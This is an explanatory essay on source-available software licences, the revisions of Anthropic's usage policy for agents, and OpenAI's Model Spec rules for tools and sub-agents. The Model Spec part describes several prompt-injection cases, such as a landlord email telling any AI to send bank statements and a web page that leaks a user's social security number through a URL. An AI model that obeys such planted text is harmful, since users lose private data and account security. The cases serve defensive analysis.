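The SSPL allows a host to compete with MongoDB if it publishes its code. Other licences forbid competing unless the host buys a separate licence. *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause* (2019) treats this difference as fundamental and criticises the open-source community for overlooking it. However, the result is much the same for a host that cannot or will not publish its code.

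#### The Commons Clause

The Commons Clause is a short condition that a licensor adds to an existing open-source licence. According to ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, it was written by the lawyer Heather Meeker, who also helped MongoDB with the SSPL. Redis Labs, the company behind the Redis database, adopted it in 2018. ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of the clause withholds the right to "Sell" the software, which includes charging for anything "whose value derives, entirely or substantially, from the functionality of the Software".

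Fir is therefore safe if booking contributes little to the value of its product. Linux Today's *The Commons Clause* interprets the clause as exempting code that is a minor part of a larger product. If most vets subscribe for the booking feature, Fir may be in breach, so its compliance could change as customers' preferences change.

The definition of selling also covers fees for consulting and support. A freelancer who charges a clinic for help with the program could breach the clause without hosting anything. *Commons Clause is a Legal Minefield and a Very Bad Idea* (2018) objected that such broad wording put at risk many people who worked with the software professionally. The wording is too broad if its purpose was to stop cloud providers from reselling programs.

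Neo4j, another database company, added the clause to AGPLv3, a licence that allows recipients to remove further restrictions. John Mark Suhy removed the clause, and Neo4j sued him and his company. In a 2023 update to *Software Freedom Ensures the True Software Commons* (2018), Kuhn reported that the courts had forbidden the removal. Kuhn, who had filed an expert report in the case, called the judgments ill-informed.

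#### The Elastic License

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine, and Kibana, a program for displaying the data in it. Version 2.0 of the Elastic License forbids anyone to offer the software as a hosted or managed service that gives users "access to any substantial set of the features or functionality of the software". The restriction depends on how much of the program customers can use, even if the program is only a small part of the product. Fir would breach this licence because vets can use nearly all of the booking program. It could comply by using the program only to display the next free appointment.

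Elastic explains the test with examples. A website for cat pictures may use Elasticsearch for its search box and show customers view-only Kibana charts. A company may not give customers direct access to substantial portions of Elasticsearch's programming interface and Kibana's screens.

The test in an earlier Elastic licence was whether access to the software was "a primary reason or substantial motivation" for people to use the service, so Fir would have needed to know why vets subscribed. Fir can apply the version 2.0 test by inspecting its own product, although it still has to judge what "substantial" means.

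#### The Business Source License

MariaDB, a database company, wrote the Business Source License as a template. The licence permits copying, modification and non-production use, and the licensor can add a grant for some production use. Each version of the software moves to an open licence after four years at most.

HashiCorp adopted the template in August 2023 for products including Terraform, a tool that sets up computing infrastructure from written descriptions. *HashiCorp's New Licensing* (2023) quotes the company's grant, which allowed production use except offering the software to others "on a hosted or embedded basis which is competitive with HashiCorp's products". If the booking program's author used these words, Fir would have to compare its product with everything the author sold. Fir could also breach the licence without changing anything, if the author later started selling software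 for vets.

*HashiCorp's New Licensing* noted that the PolyForm Shield licence already covered new products in its text, whereas HashiCorp had to cover them in its published FAQ. In October HashiCorp moved that protection into the licence grant. The revised text in HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) forbids hosting or embedding the software "in order to compete with HashiCorp's paid version(s)" of it. It defines a competitive offering as a paid product that "significantly overlaps" with the paid version's capabilities. A product that does not compete when it first goes on sale does not become competitive if HashiCorp later adds capabilities.

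With this wording, Fir only has to consider the author's paid booking program, but it is probably still in breach if that program does much the same as Fir's booking feature. Making booking free within the subscription might not help, because HashiCorp's *License FAQ* (2023) has treated a free service as paid since February 2024 if customers receive support for it as part of a broader paid offering. HashiCorp calls these answers binding, but it can add to them. In April 2024 it added that letting customers run Terraform from a container they supply themselves counts as embedding.

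| Licence | What the trigger measures | Fir's booking feature |
|---|---|---|
| SSPL, version 1 | Whether third parties can use the program's functionality as a service | Owes source on the literal wording, nothing on MongoDB's reading |
| Commons Clause | How much of a paid product's value comes from the program | Allowed if booking is a minor part of the product |
| Elastic License 2.0 | How much of the program customers can use | Forbidden |
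| Business Source License with HashiCorp's October 2023 grant | Overlap with the licensor's paid version | Probably forbidden if the author sells a similar paid version |

### Forks and returns to open source

Elasticsearch and Kibana were originally released under the permissive Apache License 2.0. In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions would be available only under the Elastic License or the SSPL. In *Amazon*, Elastic blamed the change on AWS, with which it also had a trademark dispute. The Open Source Initiative's board responded in *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* that the change showed only that open-source licences no longer suited Elastic's business model, not that the licences had a gap.

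The following week, in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, AWS announced a fork (a separately developed version) of Elasticsearch, based on version 7.10, which was still under the Apache licence. AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch* later listed Red Hat, SAP, Capital One and Logz.io as supporters and named Amazon as the fork's main steward. AWS also planned to rename its Amazon Elasticsearch Service after the fork.

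In 2024 Elastic added AGPLv3 as a third option and said that its earlier change of licence had "worked", because Amazon was now "fully invested in their fork" and most of the confusion between the two companies' products had gone. Elasticsearch thus returned to open source under a licence it had not used before. The new option covers only the free portions of the source code, according to Elastic's *DevRel newsletter September 2024* (2024). ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust* reported that the ready-to-run copies kept their existing terms.

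Redis made a similar change in March 2024, moving new versions of its database from the permissive BSD licence to a choice between the SSPL and its own licence. geek.co.il's *Imported Rant* (2024) defended the change, arguing that only section 13 meaningfully separates the SSPL from the GPL and that it makes things harder only for cloud providers. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched a fork called Valkey the same month, with AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle among its backers. Redis added AGPLv3 as an option in May 2025.

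HashiCorp's opponents first asked it to reverse its decision. In the manifesto of OpenTofu, the fork they later created, they called the grant vague and asked what would happen if HashiCorp changed its interpretation of "competitive". The Linux Foundation (2023) took on the fork in September 2023. OpenTofu's backers included Harness, Gruntwork, Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, and it had pledges from more than 140 organisations and a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for five years. Voss dates its first stable release to January 2024.

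### Drafting and market power

The forks are poor evidence about the wording of the new licences. AWS could build on a version that neither the SSPL nor the Elastic License covered, so it did not look for a gap in either. No wording in the new licences could have prevented this. AWS did need engineers who knew the code, and it reported making more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library on which Elasticsearch depends.

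A smaller host may not have that choice. Upsun, which runs databases and search engines for its customers, concluded that the SSPL would require it to release all the tooling behind its service, while the AGPL would require it to release only its changes to the programs. Smaller companies can sometimes pool enough developers to maintain a fork, as they did with OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, but Terraform was unusually widely used.

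Elastic's return to open source also had more to do with the market than with the wording of licences. In 2024 Elastic thought that the AGPL, whose text had not changed since 2007, might be "enough for infrastructure software like us". The market had changed, because Amazon now sold a different program under a different name. Elastic counted this as success, although it had not obtained any of Amazon's hosting code, which the SSPL was designed to make providers share.

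The OSI was right that Elastic's original licence, Apache, had no gap, because it is permissive by design. MongoDB had a stronger case that its original licence, the AGPL, had one, because section 13 is narrower than the preamble.

The evidence about drafting comes from the licensors' corrections. MongoDB had to propose a narrower trigger because any one of its three descriptions was enough to set off the original, and HashiCorp rewrote its grant within about two months. In both cases the faults mattered most to companies like Fir, which the licensors said they did not mean to restrict. However, SonarSource's *What I learned from the Server Side Public License* argues that a company selling exceptions to its own licence has an incentive to keep the licence unclear, because worried users are more likely to pay.

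## How AI usage policies moved from chat to agents

Fir, which sells software to vets, had to read each licence closely to learn whether its booking feature triggered a duty. A business that builds on an AI model has to read the provider's usage policy just as closely. Anthropic keeps its superseded policies online, so anyone can trace how one rule changed as its models moved from chat windows to agents.

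*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of Anthropic's usage policy, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026. The version of 6 June 2024 has the same three-part structure as the 2026 text: prohibitions that apply to everyone, further requirements for high-risk uses, and rules for particular products such as chatbots.

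### Whom the policy binds

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) applied to anyone who used its tools and services, but its most detailed rules applied only to businesses. Those rules banned automated decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and required a professional to check legal, medical or financial advice before it reached a consumer. This division roughly matched the deployment modes of the time, when individuals used a chat window and businesses built products on the API.

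The June 2024 text applied its universal prohibitions to individuals, developers and businesses. The September 2025 text, which Rijo quotes, covered anyone who "can submit inputs" to Anthropic's products, including through resellers. The 2026 text covers anyone who actually submits inputs and lists the groups this includes.

With an agent, it is harder to tell who submits the inputs. A user may type one sentence, and the harness then sends the model dozens of web pages, tool results and messages from other programs. The harness is software and cannot be a party to a contract, so the policy needs another way to assign responsibility for the results.

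The wording may also bind people who do not know that they are using Claude. If an employer's website passes uploaded CVs to the model, a job applicant submits an input and is arguably an end user of a product that integrates Claude. This rarely matters, but it could if the applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the model to rank the CV first. The policy prohibits bypassing a product's restrictions through prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). The applicant may therefore have breached the policy, but has no account that Anthropic could suspend.

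### What triggers the high-risk requirements

In June 2024 Anthropic replaced its ban on automated hiring decisions with conditions. These applied to any "integration" in one of seven areas, including law, healthcare, automatically published journalism, and employment. The employment area included resume screening and hiring tools. "Integration" sounds like software built on the API, but the policy defined it as any use case involving Anthropic's products.

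The policy required a qualified professional in the field to review advice, recommendations or subjective decisions before anyone released or finalised them. This requirement applied only to material for consumers or the general public and to "decisions made about an individual". In other cases, the policy strongly encouraged human review but did not require it.

As businesses used Claude more widely, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described the requirements more narrowly, as applying when a model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* interpreted this as excluding "internal business applications", which would exempt most hiring software.

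The human-review clause was broader. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause as covering advice, recommendations and subjective decision-making "directly affecting individuals or consumers". Rejecting a job applicant directly affects an individual, whether or not the applicant sees the model's output. The announcement had divided uses into consumer-facing ones and dealings between businesses, and hiring is neither. A customer who relied on the announcement could have left out a check the clause required.

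The 2026 text resolves this conflict. The requirements apply to Anthropic's customers and users whenever they use its products to make a "High-risk AI Recommendation", and eleven numbered areas define that term by listing acts. For employment, the acts are:

- screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates
- hiring, promoting or demoting someone
- setting or changing shifts, hours or pay
- evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour, including through discipline or dismissal.

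The requirements apply whether the recommendation appears in a chat window, a database or an email. Journalism is no longer on the list, as Rijo notes, so they do not require a publisher to have a professional review every automatically written article. Separate requirements cover hardware that can injure people.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports Anthropic's position that the duties have stayed the same and that the policy now states more precisely when they apply. For human review, this is largely right judging by the clauses rather than the 2025 announcement. The clauses covered decisions about individuals in all three years.

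The duty to tell people that AI was involved has changed. In June 2024 a business had to tell its "customers or end users". In September 2025 it had to tell individuals if it presented the model's outputs directly to them. Since November 2026 it has had to tell anyone who receives advice or is the subject of a decision based on a high-risk recommendation.

### Ranking job applicants under each version

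Suppose a supermarket chain advertises for a store manager and receives 400 applications. It could use Claude in three ways.

- **Chat.** An experienced recruiter pastes the CVs into a chat window and asks for a ranking. She compares it with the CVs and chooses eight people to interview.
- **Internal pipeline.** The chain's recruitment software sends each application to Claude through the API and stores a score. Recruiters see the top 30 candidates. The software sends the other 370 a standard rejection letter.
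- **Agent.** An agent scores applications as they arrive, writes to the people it rejects and closes their files. A recruiter reads a summary once a week.

The 2023 policy allowed the chat because the recruiter made the decision, but it prohibited the automated decisions that the pipeline and the agent each made about whom to reject.

The June 2024 text allowed all three uses if a professional reviewed the decisions in time. The recruiter using the chat reviewed them, but nobody reviewed the 370 rejections in the pipeline or those the agent sent, so both of those uses breached the policy. It was unclear whether the chain had to tell the applicants about the AI, because as applicants they were not its customers, and most had not used its recruitment software in the ordinary sense. A separate rule required external-facing agents to tell their users that they were AI, but it is unclear whether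 the applicants counted as users, as it was for the landlords in the earlier case.

The need for review was much the same under the September 2025 clause, although a reader of the announcement might have thought the pipeline was exempt. Disclosure depended on whether the agent had written the rejection. If it had, the applicant received a model's output directly, so the chain had to disclose the use of AI "at the beginning of each session", even though an email has no session. The chain had no duty to disclose if the pipeline sent a standard letter, because the applicant then saw only the result of the model's output, not the output itself. Two applicants with the same score could therefore have had different rights to disclosure.

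The 2026 text requires the same things for all three uses. A qualified person must review the ranking before the chain uses it to implement a decision, and the chain must tell the applicants that AI helped to produce it. In the pipeline, a recruiter has to review the low scores before the software sends the letters. The agent has to stop for review after scoring an applicant and before writing to them.

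| Policy | Chat | Internal pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| June 2024 | Review required; duty to tell applicants unclear | Review required; duty to tell applicants unclear | Review required; duty to tell applicants unclear |
| September 2025 | Review required by the clause; no duty to tell applicants | Review required by the clause, but not on Tech Edition's reading; no duty to tell applicants | Review required by the clause; applicants must be told |
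| November 2026 | Review required; applicants must be told | Review required; applicants must be told | Review required; applicants must be told |

The 2026 text also defines a qualified person as someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. That person must review the recommendation "meaningfully", have authority to change it and remain responsible for the result. The text does not set a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases. If a recruiter approves 370 rejections with one click, the review is probably not meaningful, but the click happens in the chain's own software. Anthropic can see requests to its model more easily than whether anyone read the answers.

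### Exclusions and favourable decisions

Anthropic excludes several kinds of work related to a high-risk recommendation from its high-risk requirements, so the supermarket chain can still automate much of the hiring process. Once a recruiter has decided whom to reject, the agent may send the letters and close the files, because a person has already made the decision. The model may also write the job advert, because that doesn't involve advice or a decision about a particular person.

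Another exclusion covers fixed rules, formulas and algorithms that leave the model no judgement about the individual. The software could reject applicants who answer "no" when the form asks whether they may legally sell alcohol. The exclusion would not cover rejecting everyone the model scored below 60, because the score would itself be the model's judgement of the applicant.

The exclusion for internal drafting, research, summarisation and analysis is harder to apply. It covers work that is not the "ultimate" recommendation. Suppose the chain stops scoring applicants and has Claude summarise each CV in three lines, which recruiters read instead of the CV. A summary that omits ten years of relevant experience can end an application just as a low score can, even though it doesn't rank anyone. If the exclusion applies, the policy has a gap, because recruiters who see only the summary won't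 notice the omission and so can't correct it.

The exception for wholly favourable decisions covers only paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit.

Hiring is not on the list, so someone must review the agent's choice before it can invite even the best candidates to an interview. A plausible reason is that candidates compete, so advancing one disadvantages another, whereas paying one valid insurance claim usually takes nothing from the next claimant. Loans are not on the list either. Borrowers compete less directly, but a loan they cannot repay benefits them only at first.

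The exception removes the review but not the duty to disclose, so when an agent pays a person's claim in full, that person should still learn that AI was involved.

### Who answers for an agent

The 2023 policy did not mention agents. The June 2024 text mentioned them once, in a rule requiring external-facing agents to disclose that they are AI. ConductAtlas records a separate clause in September 2025, under which agentic uses "must still comply with the Usage Policy". The 2026 text drops the word "still" and adds a sentence making users responsible for what their agents do.

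An agent thus has no separate permissions, so a person may not have an agent do anything the policy prohibits them from doing with Claude. Cornelißen concludes that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted on its own initiative. The clause makes no exception for an agent that misunderstands its task or follows an instruction hidden on a web page.

The policy also doesn't specify how two companies share responsibility. If a vendor builds the hiring agent and the supermarket chain deploys it, both appear to be responsible for the rejections. The vendor might have designed the agent to send letters immediately, and the chain might have switched off an approval step. Anthropic can still act against whichever account it controls.

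For individuals, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) had already made users responsible for "Actions", which it defines as things the service does on their behalf, such as manipulating software. The terms also warn users not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". Users can do this with an answer in a chat, because they can check it before using it. But checking an email after an agent has sent it is too late to prevent a mistake. Adding "or Actions" extended a rule about answers to cover what agents do, without giving users a practical way to comply.

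Anthropic has also changed some of the verbs in its prohibitions. In June 2024 the policy prohibited using Claude to "generate content for" fraud, scams, phishing and malware. The 2026 text also prohibits users from undertaking or facilitating these activities. The older phrase fits a chat in which the model writes a fraudulent email for a person to send, but it fits less well when an agent opens the accounts, contacts the victims and moves the money. Other parts of the 2024 policy did prohibit illegal activity in general.

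The rule on criminal justice changed in the opposite direction. In June 2024 it covered making "determinations", with parole and sentencing as examples. The 2026 text prohibits using Claude to "make or suggest decisions", including decisions to investigate or arrest someone. The rule now clearly covers a chat in which an officer asks Claude whom to arrest, even if the officer makes the final choice. Drafters who consider only what an agent might do on its own could overlook how advice in a chat influences people's decisions.

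#### A separate list of examples

In August 2025 Anthropic added a section to its usage policy on compromising computers and networks, citing as one reason the growing abilities of tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent. It also published guidance for agents in its help centre. The guidance does not replace the policy, and Anthropic can add examples to the guidance without rewriting the conditions that trigger the policy.

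Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of how general prohibitions apply to agents. The ban on spam covers flooding a crisis helpline, that on fake engagement covers clicking on social media posts in bulk, and that on unauthorised access covers using stored credentials to enter someone else's account. The list is not exhaustive and has no examples about hiring, but Anthropic promises to update it as agents become more capable.

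A separate list of examples can become inconsistent with the policy it explains. The 2026 policy requires the consent of the person being targeted or tracked, but the examples prohibit agents from tracking people's activities "without notification or consent", so a company might infer that notifying its employees is enough. Another example prohibits any use of facial recognition software, which, read literally, includes an agent that sorts a family's holiday photos by face. This example is useful only to someone who also reads the rule, because the heading above it limits it to surveillance and unauthorised data collection, and the 2026 policy permits tracking in consumer apps where users have opted in.

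#### Acting on suspicion

Rijo points out that the 2026 text lets Anthropic act against an account on suspicion of a violation, whereas the 2025 text let it act if it "learned" of one. The 2026 text also adds warnings and limits as possible responses.

The change applies to every deployment mode, but it affects agents more because they can contact thousands of people before a provider has established what happened. It also puts legitimate customers at more risk. An agent that tests a company's own computers for weaknesses may look like an attacker until someone checks who owns the computers. The milder responses help because they let Anthropic limit an account while it investigates, without cutting the customer off.

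### Third-party agents on consumer subscriptions

The rules described so far depend mainly on what people do with Claude, but others depend on how an agent connects to it. An individual can pay for a subscription to use Claude in Anthropic's own apps, while a developer normally connects software with an API key. Some users connected independent agents through their subscriptions instead of the API.

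The Anthropic consumer terms of October 2025 already prohibited access "through automated or non-human means", except through an API key or where the company explicitly permitted it. Anthropic's own agents rely on the second exception. The company's terms page places Claude Code and Claude Cowork under the consumer terms when people use them through individual plans and under the commercial terms when they use them through the API, so the same task can fall under either contract.

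On 9 January 2026, according to 2026-aihackers.pages.dev, Anthropic introduced technical measures to block outside tools that posed as Claude Code, which stopped many unofficial harnesses from working. Anthropic clarified its consumer terms on 18 February, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. The clarification covered how agents authenticate, or prove to Anthropic which account they are using. It affected agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and manage tasks across other services.

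The February date may not mark a new version of the contract. When ConductAtlas (2026) captured the consumer terms on 21 October, they were still dated 8 October 2025. In any case, the ban on automated access predated the dispute over OpenClaw.

The November 2026 usage policy targets businesses that supply such access. It prohibits reselling or proxying Claude through unauthorised means, such as services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions". It also covers services that misrepresent which product or client is in use. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home on a personal subscription may not be providing access to anyone else, so a complaint against that person would more naturally rest on the consumer terms.

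This rule leaves a gap if it is meant to prevent harm by agents, because the same agent can do the same things with an API key. It makes more sense as a way to control how customers obtain and pay for the service. It may also help Anthropic identify the software making the requests, which is hidden when a tool poses as Claude Code.

A similar issue arises when Claude's users send agents to other companies' websites. The 2026 policy, unlike the June 2024 text, prohibits circumventing other platforms' terms or guardrails. If a job board bars automated visitors, an employer whose agent evades that restriction may breach both the board's terms and Anthropic's policy. A change in the board's rules can therefore put the employer in breach of Anthropic's policy, even if the agent and the policy's wording stay the same.

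### Government customers

The policy can also vary by customer. In June 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its use restrictions to their public mission and legal authority. The 2026 text keeps this provision's wording. For each such contract, Anthropic must judge that the restrictions and safeguards adequately reduce the harms the policy addresses.

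The universal standards apply to all users and use cases, but a contract may give a particular agency different restrictions. The clause that allows this does not distinguish between chat, an internal pipeline and an agent, and it does not require a new assessment when the agency moves from one to another. An exception that was safe when an analyst read every answer could become less safe when software acts on the answers, unless the contract limits the deployment mode.

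The clause also does not require Anthropic to publish these contracts, so people affected by an agency's use of Claude cannot tell from the public policy alone which restrictions apply. There is a practical case for varying restrictions by contract, because a public body may have legal duties that a commercial customer lacks. But it makes the protection depend on Anthropic's judgement when it signs the contract.

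### One policy or a rule for each mode

The hiring example supports using a single trigger for all deployment modes. The applicant has the same interest in a fair decision whether a recruiter consults a chat window or an agent sends the letter. Under the 2025 disclosure clause, the chain could avoid telling applicants by keeping the model's output inside its own database, but under the 2026 text it gains nothing by changing the deployment mode.

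With a single trigger, drafters also don't have to predict the next product. The 2026 employment item would cover a voice assistant that ranked applicants, even though it doesn't mention voice assistants. The 2025 disclosure clause, by contrast, tied its minimum requirement to a session, which fit the agent's email poorly.

The policy overreaches in small cases. Suppose a parent asks Claude which of three babysitters to hire. The parent is using Claude to rank candidates, and the policy covers individuals as well as businesses. On a literal reading, the parent must be qualified to evaluate the ranking and must tell all three babysitters that AI helped produce it. The same requirements apply to a chain that processes thousands of applications. An exemption for private households might fix this, but a family hiring a full-time carer can affect someone's livelihood as much as a company can.

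Chat also creates a more basic difficulty, because the high-risk requirements fit a user who passes Claude's advice to someone else, such as a clinic advising a patient. The policy requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations before they reach anyone who might rely on them. But someone who asks Claude about their own symptoms is both the user and the recipient, and gets the answer as soon as Claude writes it. The requirements probably do not apply in this case, because the user is receiving a recommendation and not providing one, but the policy would be clearer if it stated this.

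Rules for particular deployment modes can give more practical instructions. An agent that works overnight needs rules about which actions must wait for approval, a question that does not arise in the same way when a recruiter reads a ranking at her desk. Hardware needs physical controls that software does not. But detailed instructions can become tied to one technology. An early Anthropic directory policy covered servers built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. It included rules about a data-transfer method that Anthropic already planned to abandon and about packages in a particular programming folder.

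The later Software Directory Policy combines the two approaches. Anthropic requires all listed software to comply with the universal standards and the high-risk requirements, then adds rules for software that connects to Claude, such as a requirement to collect only the data it needs. If a new kind of connection replaces MCP, the general requirements still apply while Anthropic rewrites the technical ones.

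This arrangement also works for the hiring agent. The general policy can require a qualified person to review each ranking before it takes effect, and guidance for agents can explain where to put the approval step and what the reviewer should see. The employer must still ensure that review happens if the guidance becomes outdated. With the guidance alone, the employer could adopt a new kind of agent that the guidance doesn't cover, and nobody would be obliged to look at the 370 applicants' applications.

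## How model specifications handle tools, other agents and side effects

Anthropic's policy makes the supermarket chain responsible for having someone review each ranking. But if an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, the model reads it before anyone at the chain knows it is there, and how the model responds depends on its training. A model specification therefore has to specify whose instructions the model should follow when it receives text from many sources, and how far it may go in acting on them.

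### What the chat format leaves open

In a simple chat, a developer writes an opening message that sets the model's task, the user types a request, and the model replies as "the assistant". The model can usually tell who wrote a piece of text from where it appears in the conversation.

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* builds on this format and gives every message a role: system (for OpenAI), developer, user, assistant (for the model itself) or tool. The application assigns these roles, which show how a message reached the model but not always who wrote it. A user may paste in an article without reading to the end. A developer can send messages in the assistant role that the model never produced. Web pages, emails and search results arrive in the tool role, whoever wrote them, and other agents have no separate role.

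When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts those are. In a chat, a user who gets an odd answer can repeat whatever was dropped. But an agent that has lost an early instruction not to contact the user's current landlord may email the landlord before anyone notices.

### The chain of command

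OpenAI deals with competing sources by giving each instruction a level of authority.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The *Model Spec* and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | The *Model Spec* and OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers' messages and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
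| User | Users' messages and some defaults in the *Model Spec* | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults explicitly |
| Guideline | Other defaults in the *Model Spec* | Anyone above, even implicitly through context |
| No authority | Tool messages, the model's own messages, quoted or untrusted text, images | Not applicable, because they do not bind the model |

The system level lets OpenAI vary its rules between products, or for users of different ages, without letting developers or users change them.

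Under the October 2025 text, the model works out what to follow in four steps.

1. It gathers every instruction in the *Model Spec* and all the unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages.
2. It gives each instruction the level of the section or message that contains it.
3. It discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake.
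4. It follows the rest. If two root-level principles conflict, it defaults to inaction.

An instruction in a tool's output has no authority unless someone with authority has delegated it. Persuasive writing does not change this, because OpenAI does not allow lower-level text to influence how the model interprets higher-level principles, whether through an order, a moral plea or a logical argument. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either, so writing a plan does not give an agent permission to carry it out.

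Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to apply the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user has delegated authority to the page, so the authority levels alone would not stop the model from following these directions. OpenAI expects the model to notice that an IT department would not normally want these steps and to ask the user about them.

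Pasted text needs similar judgement. In another example, a user pastes a list of productivity tips that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The text is unquoted and in a user message, so going by role alone, it has the user's authority. The compliant response drafts the summary the user wanted, points out the request and doesn't act on it unless the user confirms it. A message's role is therefore only a first indication of who wrote the text.

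### An instruction inside an email

Suppose the user who wants a cheaper flat tells a search agent to email landlords and arrange viewings, but not to spend money without asking. A landlord offers a viewing on Tuesday at four. In the same email, the landlord requests three months of bank statements and adds that any AI reading the message should send them at once and then delete it.

The email reaches the agent as a tool message. According to the 2025 text, the agent should ignore such content unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. Read literally, the rule would make the agent ignore the appointment too, so it could never arrange anything. The rule makes more sense if it lets the agent use facts from the email without taking orders from it. The agent accepts Tuesday at four because the user asked for viewings and the email shows how to get one.

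The bank statements are a harder case. Landlords often want proof of income, so sending the statements might help the user get the flat. But they are sensitive and the user asked only for viewings, so the agent should ask the user before sending them. Deleting the email does nothing for the user, so the agent has no reason to do it.

Suppose the search agent passes the task to a booking agent with the message "Confirm the viewing and send any documents the landlord needs". The booking agent has not seen the user's instructions, and its response depends on the role the harness gives this message. If the message has the user role, the landlord's request gains the user's authority by passing through another model. If it has the tool role, it carries no authority, and the booking agent needs an instruction from the developer before it can act on anything the search agent sends. Neither role fits,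 because the search agent may arrange viewings for the user but may not share the user's bank statements.

OpenAI's 2025 text makes the delegating agent responsible for its sub-agents. An agent may create them only if an applicable instruction explicitly authorises this. It must then ensure that its sub-agents, and any agents they delegate to, keep to the same limits and respect any later changes, including an order to stop. The search agent should therefore have passed on the limit on what it may send. But if it summarised the email carelessly, the booking agent receives an ordinary-looking request and cannot tell that it came from a landlord.

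The October 2026 note against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action is broader than the 2025 duty, because it covers any restriction and does not require a second agent. If the search agent may not send the statements, it also may not put them in a shared folder and email the landlord a link. The 2025 duty covers the careless summary more clearly, though, because "getting round" a restriction suggests that the agent knows about it.

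The booking agent's report is also only information. If it reads "viewing confirmed, now pay the deposit", it gives the search agent a fact and a suggestion, but not permission to pay.

### Scope of autonomy

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command also covers incomplete instructions, especially where an agent has to fill in details while controlling its effects on the world. The 2025 Model Spec handles these cases with a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between the user and the model about which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. OpenAI does not want the model to ask before every step, because users who receive constant requests may get used to approving all of them.

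A product can set the scope in advance. If a programmer has selected an option to apply code changes automatically, a request to fix a bug includes permission to edit the file. For less predictable tasks, the model can propose a scope. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London, and the model first lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings. The user had not mentioned a budget, so the list lets them correct the assumed figure before the model spends anything.

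OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form that the platform can check and enforce. With the fields it suggests, the flat hunter's record might be:

- allowed tools: email and calendar
- latest time: Friday at 18:00
- maximum cost: nothing
- tool constraints: no email attachments
- additional details: do not contact the current landlord, and ask before sharing financial documents.

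The harness could then block an attachment even if the model misunderstood the task. The search agent could also give the booking agent this record instead of a summary, which might omit some of the limits.

The model must stay within the scope even when going outside it would benefit the user. Suppose a landlord offers the ideal flat at midnight but wants a £100 deposit within the hour. The model can notify the user, but if the user is asleep, the flat goes to someone else. OpenAI accepts such losses so that users can rely on the limits they set. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model needs explicit authorisation to hack, deceive, acquire resources, modify itself or create sub-agents.

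### Reversibility, proportion and questions

The 2025 text requires actions to be proportionate to the objective, even when they are within the scope. The model should avoid effects the task does not need, particularly lasting ones the user would not have expected, and prefer approaches that disrupt other people as little as possible. It should also prefer actions it can undo itself over ones the user would have to undo.

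When a user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the response OpenAI marks as compliant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving clears the inbox just as well and lets the user recover anything the model misjudged.

Before an irreversible step, the model may need to make a backup, do a trial run or record how to undo what it has done. It should also consider what would happen if the system stopped halfway. If the flat-hunting agent cancels the old lease before the user has signed a new one, a crash between the two steps could leave the user without a home.

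Even reading a web page can have a side effect. In another example, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a website contains an instruction for the model to open an address that includes the user's social security number and income. Opening it would send both to whoever runs the site. A rule about what the model may reveal in its replies would not cover this, because the disclosure happens in a request the user may never see.

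OpenAI's list of side effects includes generating text, because this uses the user's time and money. By that definition, almost everything a model does has a side effect, so the rule would be too broad if it did not also require proportionality.

The value of a clarifying question also depends on the deployment mode. In a chat, the model can often give its best guess, state its assumptions and let the user correct it. When an agent is unsure of the user's goals, OpenAI wants it to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage. For example, an agent that is 95% sure of what the user wants need not ask before archiving a newsletter if a mistake would do no harm. But if wrongly cancelling a lease would cost £6,000, the expected cost is £300, which far outweighs the inconvenience of a question.

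### From May 2024 to October 2026

OpenAI published the first *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024, then revised it five times in 2025 and twice in 2026, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 that compares the two 2026 versions.

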